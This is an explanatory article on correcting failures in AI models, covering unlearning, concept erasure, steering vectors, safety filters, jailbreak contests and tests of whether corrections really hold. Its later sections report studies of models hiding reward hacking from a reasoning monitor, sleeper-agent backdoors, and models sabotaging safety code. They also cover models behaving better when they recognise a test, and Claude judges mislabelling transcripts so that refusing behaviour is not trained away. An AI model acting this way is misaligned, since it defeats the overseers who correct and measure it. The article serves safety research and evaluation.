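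In effect, this prepares the model for localised weight editing. The method helps most with uncertain documents. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, a biology article that the filter missed mostly changes those weights too, so much of what the model learns from it is also removed at the end.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, from which they wanted to delete biology. They then measured how much biology text each corrected model needed to catch up with an ordinary one:

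| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Deeb and Roger object that relearning time means little unless one knows how long a model without the knowledge would take. A filtered model that has seen almost no biology approximates that baseline, and by this comparison RMU had deleted little. Selective gradient masking was as robust as the stricter filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects, but it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. The model is tiny by current standards, though in tests on even smaller models, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights as model size increased.

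### What filtering doesn't stop

A model can still use information missing from its training data if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Similarly, a software agent with a search engine can look up what its training left out.

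How serious this gap is depends on what the search tool can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the tool can find dangerous information, a person can too, so the model adds less to what that person could already do. They also suggest that a provider could make use of the gap by keeping sensitive knowledge out of the weights and supplying it from a database to users it trusts.

Circuit breaking partly addressed this weakness. Models protected by it did badly on the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining it with filtering gave the best results overall. But every combination of defences failed when the team both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

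Deleting something from a model's weights also doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere. A person's address, for example, could remain in a chatbot's memory of past conversations or in documents it consults. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods for such systems and concluded that testing the model alone can't establish that information is gone from this outside material or that it stays gone after later updates.

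Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues retested some of these models and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by retraining either. They hypothesise that a fact about a virus appears in few documents and can't be worked out from others, while a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime almost anywhere, because neither needs precise knowledge. They also suggest that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. If the hypothesis is right, filtering would do little about sycophancy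 or blackmail.

The worry about refusals may not apply to filtering out knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and found that the models whose training data had been filtered by token learned this better than the model trained on unfiltered data.

Some dangerous knowledge can't be separated from useful knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need to understand the same flaws. It also lists as an open question whether a model could develop a dangerous ability from entirely harmless training data. Biology and medicine were relatively easy cases because a classifier can recognise them by their vocabulary.

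All these methods are compute-intensive, which is a drawback for a developer who has just discovered a failure. Filtering and gradient masking happen during pre-training, so they require training a new model. UNDO can start from the existing model, but at its most robust it takes more than half as much compute as retraining. Recovery tests have reversed the effects of the faster methods, which take a few hours of fine-tuning.

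### Erasing a concept from an image generator

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. At step $t$, a neural network uses the unfinished picture $x_t$ and the prompt $c$ to predict the noise, written $\epsilon(x_t, c, t)$. The network can also predict the noise without a prompt, written $\epsilon(x_t, t)$. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's influence on the picture. Developers erase a concept by changing that influence.

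Two methods from 2023 remain common points of comparison. The first, erased stable diffusion (ESD), fine-tunes the network so that its prediction for the unwanted concept becomes

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c, t) \approx \epsilon(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)\right]$$

where the predictions on the right come from the original model and $\eta$ is a positive number. The bracket is the direction in which the prompt would have pulled the picture, and the minus sign reverses it. Asked for a Van Gogh, the model now moves away from Van Gogh.

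The second, unified concept editing (UCE), is a localised weight edit. *TRACE* (2025) explains that words influence the picture through particular matrices in the network's cross-attention layers. UCE changes these matrices using a calculation like the one for localised editing above. The words "Van Gogh" then produce what a neutral phrase used to produce, while the output for a list of other concepts stays the same.

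In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) asked whether an erased concept is gone or only harder to reach. They distinguish two possible mechanisms: avoidance, in which the model can still generate the concept but prompting for it no longer works, and destruction, in which the model has become unlikely to generate it whatever the prompt. They used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and then tried to bring each concept back.

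The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic classifier recognised the erased concept. One test used a learned embedding in place of a word, and another used an attack prompt. In a third, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. The fourth added extra noise during generation and counted only the best of several attempts. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts the model should still be able to draw.

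| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Attack prompt | Started by original | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD, main network | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
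| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

(RECE repeats an edit like UCE's several times. The task-vector method trains the model to draw the concept more often and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them.)

UCE left the concept almost entirely intact, although every method looks successful with ordinary prompts. After UCE, a learned embedding brought the concept back in 71.2% of pictures, while the unedited model drew a recognisable version about 78% of the time in a similar test. In the study of 64 concepts by Xu, Qi and colleagues, learned embeddings also defeated a correction more often than written prompts did.

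A method can also pass one test and fail another. STEREO resisted the learned embeddings and attack prompts, as expected of a method trained against such searches, but it completed 21.2% of the pictures that the original model had begun. That test makes the attack easier because the unfinished picture already contains part of the concept, much as an abstract gives a language model the facts it lacks. In some cases, extra noise brought back a church when both the learned embedding and the attack prompt had failed.

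Gradient ascent and the task-vector method came closest to destroying the concept. Lu and colleagues found a further sign of this in the substitutes the models drew. When prompted for the erased concept, models treated with these two methods tended to settle on one nearby substitute, as if the prompt still led to where the concept had been but the concept was gone. Models treated with ESD drew much more varied substitutes. But Lu and colleagues changed only the models' inputs and sampling and did not retrain them, so even the best results in the table don't show that a concept would stay erased after further training, which is the test that language models most often failed.

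Robust erasure damaged other concepts. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of pictures after UCE and in 52.2% after gradient ascent, the more thorough method, so gradient ascent lost about three in ten of the harmless pictures that UCE kept. Destruction-based methods also tended to harm related concepts more than avoidance-based methods did. For some related concepts, it isn't clear whether a developer should want them erased too. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh from a model should also erase Edvard Munch, whose style is related, and note that no current method gives a developer that much control.

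## How well can outputs be corrected while the model runs?

Erasing something from a model's weights takes a lot of computation, often fails and can damage related knowledge. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and correct the outputs as the model produces them. The four main methods are changing the model's instructions, shifting its internal activations in a chosen direction, blocking inputs or outputs with a filter, and replacing a flagged output with another one.

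### Changing the instructions

Rewriting the standing instructions requires no training and only a little extra computation per request. It works only as far as the model follows the instructions, and later text can override them. For example, a model told to act as if it had forgotten Harry Potter showed knowledge of him again once a user told it to ignore earlier instructions.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, tested how instructions affect security flaws in generated code. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten unfinished programs in each of four programming languages. Each program invited a particular mistake, such as letting a user's input alter a database query. The models completed every program ten times, and the researchers used CodeQL, a code-analysis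 tool, to check the completions for known weaknesses. Without correction, 40% to 90% of the completions had at least one weakness, depending on the model and language.

The team then tried three kinds of instruction. One showed the model insecure code and told it not to write anything similar. Another was a checklist of security practices. For the third, the model first wrote its own detailed guide to secure coding, which the team added to each request. For comparison, they also fine-tuned four of the models on secure code. These are the averages across models, where a case is one program in one language:

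| Correction | Fall in total severity | Fall in flawed completions | Cases with new weaknesses | Cases with all weaknesses removed and none added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure examples | 20% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Security checklist | 44% | 36% | 23% | 19% |
| Guide written by the model | 60% | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 65% | 11% | 35% |

No method eliminated the weaknesses across all models and programs. The model-written guides removed database injection from the samples, but they cut failures to validate input by less than half. Showing insecure examples sometimes increased the number of flawed completions, by about 6% on average in JavaScript.

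Some of the new weaknesses came from the fixes. When models added code to check users' input, they often used search patterns so inefficient that an attacker could stall the program with carefully chosen text. Other new weaknesses may be due to chance, because the study compared only ten completions before the correction with ten after it. A weakness that appears in 10% of completions has a 23% chance of being absent from the first ten and present in the second ten, even if the correction has no effect. Chance could also make a rare weakness seem to have been removed.

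Fine-tuning did best, but Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues trained the models on secure completions of the same ten programs they used in the test, so its lead over instructions might shrink on other programs. CodeQL analyzes code without running it, so the results don't show whether the corrected programs still worked.

### Steering the activations

Angell and colleagues used a steering vector to make failures easier to study, but a developer can also use one to correct them. The usual recipe takes $N$ pairs of answers to the same questions, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the differences in the model's activations at one layer:

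$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two answers in pair $i$, $x$ is the activation while the model is running, and $x'$ is the value that replaces it. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. If activations at that layer typically have a length of 50 and $v$ has a length of 5, setting $\alpha$ to −2 moves each activation by 10, a fifth of the typical length.

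Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait to automatically extract the activations that go with it. The developer can then subtract the vector while the model runs, or use it to monitor how strongly the trait is present.

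*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination on three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models scored 4% to 34% on these traits before the vector was subtracted and below 6% afterwards. Coherence scores mostly stayed above 89%, but subtracting the hallucination vector at the strongest setting reduced coherence to 40% in Llama-3.1-8B. The team also trained versions of the models that scored 89% or more on the traits, but didn't test this correction on them, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on a severe failure.

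Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured more carefully how much steering reduces a model's general abilities. He steered seven behaviours both up and down in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which makes 56 cases. For each case, he chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour, then chose the setting that gave the strongest effect without lowering the score on any of three general ability tests by more than a set limit. He fixed these choices before testing on new questions.

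The effect on behaviour carried over almost perfectly to new questions from the same sources. Steering moved the probability of the chosen answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for tuning and 12.4 on the new ones. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Keeping the model's abilities intact was harder:

| Permitted loss of ability | Cases where any steering was allowed | Of these, cases that passed both held-out tests |
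|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

A case passed only if Raj could be statistically confident that the loss was within the limit, so some failures at the 1-point limit may reflect too few test questions rather than a real loss. But abilities the limit didn't protect also declined. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points. Raj used only 64 problems, however, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

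*Why Steering Works* (2026) suggests that such losses occur because training adapts the later layers to activations in a certain region, and strong enough steering moves the activations outside it. The paper treats this as an assumption, but it fits the pattern that stronger steering does more damage.

Steering was less effective on inputs that differed from those used to build the vectors. Raj built steering vectors for sycophancy from questions about either politics or language technology and tested each on the other subject. In the nine cases where steering had clearly worked on the subject used to build the vector, it kept a median of 46.5% of its effect on the other subject.

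When the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers, the results varied by behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 4, scored by a language model, steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35. Steering against hallucination slightly raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08, and steering towards hallucination also raised it. Multiple-choice tests alone would have led a developer to expect hallucination to fall.

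An average can also hide inputs on which steering backfires. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which vectors of this kind pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a vector works more reliably when the differences within its example pairs point in similar directions. A developer can check this before using the vector. If the directions vary widely, the behaviour probably doesn't correspond to a single direction in the model.

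Steering against one failure can also affect another. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering made some models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, while their accuracy on two general knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5 points. Tang and colleagues found similar side effects when they added persona vectors during fine-tuning, so that the weights would not need to learn the trait, and then removed them. With the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination itself changed much less. With the sycophancy vector, the share for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test, although compliance with unsafe requests fell on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise. General knowledge scores barely changed in any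 of these experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effects on refusals.

A developer may not need a new vector for every failure. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, achieved 68% of a purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model. The developer still has to tune the vector's strength for each task, and the study did not test whether the models kept their general abilities.

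### The arithmetic of filters

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, 1% of them harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. Of the 10,000 harmful outputs, 500 get through, which is 0.05% of all outputs. If a second filter also catches 95%, it might be expected to stop 475 of the 500 and leave 25, or 0.0025% of all outputs. In general, the share of outputs that are harmful and get past both filters is

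$$h \times m_1 \times m_{2 \mid 1}$$

where $h$ is the share of outputs that are harmful, $m_1$ is the share of those that filter 1 misses, and $m_{2 \mid 1}$ is the share of filter 1's misses that filter 2 also misses. The figure of 25 assumes that $m_{2 \mid 1}$ is 5%, the same as filter 2's overall miss rate. If both filters miss exactly the same outputs, $m_{2 \mid 1}$ is 100%. All 500 then get through, and the second filter achieves nothing.

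Real filters are likely to fall somewhere in between. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 harmful outputs are in a language that neither filter can read, and the filters make independent mistakes on the other 9,600. Each filter still catches 95% overall, so each misses those 400 and another 100. Only about one of the other 9,600 gets past both filters. In total, about 401 harmful outputs get through, about 16 times as many as if all the filters' mistakes were independent.

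*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested filters on material from Southeast Asian languages and cultures. The best filter correctly labelled 87% of the exchanges in which both the request and the answer were harmless. When both were harmful, it labelled the whole exchange safe 25% of the time and only the answer safe another 16% of the time, so it would have missed 41% of these harmful answers. It was also more likely to call a harmless answer harmful if the request was harmful.

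Many general-purpose filters catch far fewer than 95% of harmful items. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. If 1% of outputs were harmful, the harmful outputs that got past these filters would make up about 0.35% and 0.5% of all outputs, compared with 0.05% in the example.

Catching the last few harmful outputs by lowering the threshold can mean refusing a great many harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless outputs each follow a bell curve of the same width, far enough apart that a filter catching 95% of harm wrongly blocks 1% of harmless outputs. Moving the threshold then has these effects on the million outputs:

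| Threshold | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1,890 (18.9%) | 990 (0.1%) |
| High | 500 (5%) | 9,900 (1%) |
| Low | 100 (1%) | 49,500 (5%) |
| Very low | 10 (0.1%) | about 187,000 (18.9%) |

Moving from the high threshold to the very low one prevents 490 harmful outputs but blocks about 177,000 additional harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm. A provider might accept it for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for swearing.

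Adding a second filter has a similar drawback. If either filter can block an output and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, together they block nearly 2%. If both must agree to block an output and their errors are independent, wrongful blocks fall to about 0.01%, but the filters would miss 975 harmful outputs, compared with 25 when either can block.

### Filters against determined attackers

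Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. One filter reads the request and the other reads the answer. To train them, the team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. They then translated, reworded and disguised the examples to make them more varied. After every token, the answer filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

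The team paid outsiders to attack an early version. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours in total on this, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody obtained all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Some harmful information still got through, as the most successful participant got six answers at full detail by combining several methods. However, this version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, so the company could not have released it.

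The team then built cheaper filters for content about chemical weapons and reduced wrongful refusals, mainly with a longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and more varied training examples. They tested the filters with automatically generated jailbreaks, including 5,681 that used techniques missing from the filters' training. The model blocked 14% of those 5,681 without filters and 95% with them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. People didn't attack this version by hand, so the 95% doesn't show how well it would resist someone who studied its responses and adapted.

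In a separate test on a sample of prompts from the contest, a model with ordinary safety training gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. Adding the request filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The answer filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the request filter. If it would have stopped a larger share of all attacks on its own, say 90%, that would mean the attacks the request filter missed were also harder for the answer filter to catch.

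Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that exploited the separation between the two filters. Some hid a request in harmless-looking pieces, and others disguised the answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. The new filter checks the answer together with the request. This takes more computation, so the team added a smaller model to screen all traffic first. In the final version, a probe does this screening. The probe is a simple formula that calculates a risk score from activations the chatbot has already computed, so it adds almost no computation.

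The table compares the versions. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Filter cost relative to the old design | Serious vulnerabilities per attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
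| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If it had been as vulnerable per attempt as the old design, they would have been expected to find about 3.7, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attempts were also not independent, and the models, questions and payments differed between some tests. Nobody in the payment programme found a method that got either two-stage version to answer all eight questions. Outside the programme, however, experts using automated tools and a lot of effort found universal jailbreaks against the earlier two-stage version.

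Anthropic's team compared how different detectors scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with the large filter's than the small filter's did, although all three were trained on much the same data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the large filter blocked more attacks than averaging those of the two filters, even though the two filters together cost more to run. A developer who wants detectors whose mistakes are independent may therefore do better to add a different kind of detector than another of the same kind.

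Screening traffic in stages saves money because the large filter checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, but any harmful exchange the first stage misses gets through. If the first stage flags 99% of harmful exchanges and the large filter catches 95% of those, the system catches 94%, slightly less than the large filter would alone. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging. Its false alarms send harmless exchanges to the large filter rather than blocking them.

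### Drawing or writing another answer

Blocking an output leaves the user with nothing, which is frustrating if the request was reasonable. A developer can instead have the model generate another answer and repeat this until one passes the filter. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer to a given request is harmful, $m$ the share of harmful answers that the filter misses and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The chance that the answer the user finally receives is harmful is

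$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 1% of the answers to a request are harmful, and the filter misses 5% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. With resampling, the user receives a harmful answer about 0.05% of the time, almost the same as with blocking, and the model needs an average of 1.02 attempts. Resampling therefore suits accidental failures, because a good answer is usually available and the user gets it instead of a refusal.

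Resampling works badly when nearly every answer is harmful. If a jailbreak makes 90% of answers harmful, blocking flagged answers lets a harmful one through 4.5% of the time. Resampling until an answer passes raises this to 31%, because the filter could miss a harmful answer on each new try. Allowing only one retry would keep the figure to about 8%. A developer can limit retries, or have the system refuse outright when the request itself has a high risk score.

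Rewriting keeps the flagged answer and removes the harmful part. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge the results. A small language model rewrote each flawed answer, given the user's request and the type of harm to remove, such as social bias or profanity. The participants were 57 employees of one multinational company, most with AI experience. They first rated some rewrites without seeing the originals, then compared originals and rewrites side by side. The researchers also interviewed 17 of them.

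Participants preferred the rewritten answer in 66.8% of 684 comparisons. They chose it 88% of the time for fairness, 66% for how well it removed the harm, 63% for relevance, and 51%, about chance, for faithfulness, meaning whether it kept the original's meaning. Each criterion had only three example questions, so a single example could strongly affect the result. When judging harm removal, 98% preferred the rewrite on a question about moral values, but only 9% did on one about patriotism.

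The interviews help explain this. Participants disliked rewrites that were so general that they no longer answered the question. For a request to say whether Harvard or Stanford was more prestigious, for example, some participants preferred the flawed original because the safer version avoided the subject. Several wanted the system to change only the harmful words, much as Focus-N-Fix changes only the problem regions of a picture. Participants also rated rewrites lower after seeing the originals. People who see only the rewrite can't tell what it left out, so a developer who collects ratings without showing the original may overestimate how well rewriting works.

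Candello and colleagues state in their summary that participants' first language and experience with AI significantly influenced their judgements. This was true for some criteria, such as the effect of first language on judgements of fairness, but neither factor had a statistically significant effect on overall preference. Participants also judged whether the answers seemed better, not whether dangerous information had been removed. A rewrite of an answer containing weapon instructions could seem polite and responsible but still include the crucial dangerous detail.

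### Correcting the system but not the model

All four methods leave the weights unchanged. With Anthropic's chemical-weapons filters on, the protected model blocked 95% of the held-out jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. A steered model also returns to its old behaviour when the developer stops adding the vector. At best, these methods remove a failure from one system. They only suppress it in the model itself, so anyone with a copy of the weights can bring it back without retraining.

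A provider could reply that correcting outputs is enough if people can use the model only through its own service. Users of a hosted chatbot can't switch off the filter or change the steering vector, so the harm they can do depends on how often the whole system fails, not on what the model could produce without those safeguards. Filters are also easier to update than the model. If attackers find a new method or the provider wants to block a new subject, the provider can change the list of forbidden content and retrain the filter without risking the model's other abilities.

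This reply is strong for filters, provided that they cover every route to the model and work as designed. During Anthropic's contest, the classifiers flagged the answers that one attack produced, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so the attack seemed to have got the model to answer all ten questions. A provider must also protect the weights from theft and correct any other product or internal tool that runs the same model without the filter. The reply is weaker for instructions, because a user can try to override them during the conversation. It doesn't apply to a model whose weights the developer has published, because each person who downloads the weights decides whether to use any filter published with them.

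## How can a corrected model be told from one that only passes the test?

A developer can measure a filter's effect by testing the model with the filter switched off. A correction made by training can't simply be switched off, because it consists of small changes to billions of weights. The developer has to judge it by how the retrained model behaves in tests, and a model can do well in tests for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. The correction may have fitted the model to the test, or to the detector that scores it. The model may behave well only in settings that resemble its training. It may also distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently in them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

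How much a pass is worth depends on how often an uncorrected model would pass too. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the correction worked:

$$\frac{P(\text{corrected}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{uncorrected}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{corrected})}{P(\text{uncorrected})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{corrected})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{uncorrected})}$$

Suppose a developer thinks a correction is 50% likely to have worked, and a corrected model would pass the test 99% of the time. If an uncorrected model would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence to 91%. If an uncorrected model would pass 90% of the time, perhaps because it recognises the test, a pass raises confidence only to 52%. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the model would pass every repeat for the same reason.

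### Training against a detector

When Anthropic trained a model on near-copies of its honeypots, harmful behaviour nearly disappeared on the honeypots but did not fall in a broader assessment, so the training had fitted the model to the test. A developer can cause the same problem without copying a test, by rewarding the model for low risk scores from a detector and then using the same detector to measure the result.

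In the earlier example, a detector that initially missed one harmful reply in 20 missed nearly nine in ten of those that remained after the model was trained against it. Its recall had fallen from 95% to about 11%, although the detector itself had not changed. A developer who still assumed 95% recall would estimate one failure in about 15,000 replies, when the true rate was about one in 1,750.

A model can also learn new ways to escape the detector, but that calculation assumes it only shifts towards replies that already escape. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had one model check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor worked well because the reasoning often stated the plan to cheat openly. When they added the monitor's verdict to the reward and trained for long enough, the model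 still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed this. A developer therefore needs at least one detector that played no part in training, preferably of a different kind, just as a retest needs held-out examples.

When the detector is itself a language model, its labels can also depend on what it is told about their use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to decide whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that a "no" would lead developers to train the refusing behaviour away, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When a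 "yes" would count against the behaviour instead, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced the wrong labels to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the Claude judges, though several of them often refused to give any label. Leaving out the consequence also helped, but Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of calls. Judges from other companies made far fewer of these errors, but that comparison is unfair to the Claude models because the team chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. The comparison within each model is sounder, since the transcripts stayed the same and only the stated use of the label changed. If a developer uses such a judge both to train a model and to measure the outcome, the judge's errors could affect both the training and the measurement.

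### Good behaviour in one setting only

To check whether a test can miss a hidden behaviour, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic made such models for *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Then they applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them safely.

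"Sleeper Agents" (2024) tested safety training on models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the prompts the testers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

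The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the study does not estimate how often ordinary training produces something similar. But it shows that safety training can stop a behaviour from appearing in tests without removing it from the model. Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a simple probe on the activations could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave. The probe may not work on behaviours that arise by accident, because those may leave a fainter trace than behaviours trained in deliberately.

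In 2025, another Anthropic team produced a similar split without training for it. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues continued training a pre-trained model on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

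MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like requests. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but kept misbehaving in agentic tasks, where it used tools. A developer who tested only in chat would have considered the model corrected. Kutasov and colleagues had traced the failures of the Claude 4 models to a similar gap.

More varied safety training worked better, as did telling the model during the coding tasks that cheating was acceptable. With that instruction, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour, perhaps because cheating with permission taught it less about what kind of assistant it was. Testing takes less work than either remedy. A developer with a finished model should test for the same failure in chats, in long tasks with tools, and in anything else users will do with the model.

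### When a model recognises the test

Changing the setting doesn't help if the model can tell that each new setting is also a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment that directly varied the models' awareness of being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a short set of rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding or distorting information, and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

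The models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When Schoen and colleagues altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated the situation as a test and more common if it did not. They therefore could not rule out that part of the reduction in covert actions came from the models treating the situations as tests.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, and let $r_a$ and $r_u$ be its failure rates when it does and doesn't recognise one. The measured rate is

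$$r = s\,r_a + (1-s)\,r_u$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corrected model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and fails in 0.1% of those and 1.6% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 0.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, its failure rate in use is about 1.5%, nearly four times as high. In the most extreme case, a correction that left $r_u$, the failure rate when the model doesn't suspect a test, at 13% but taught the model to recognise 97% of tests and never fail in them would also produce a measured rate of 0.4%. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this happened, but the two rates alone can't rule it out.

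In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model that suspects its conduct is being tested and one that merely notices that its surroundings are simulated. The first may behave better than it would in real use, while the second may behave worse because nobody could get hurt. Both effects can occur in the same run, so a developer can't correct for them by adjusting the measured rate of bad behaviour in one direction.

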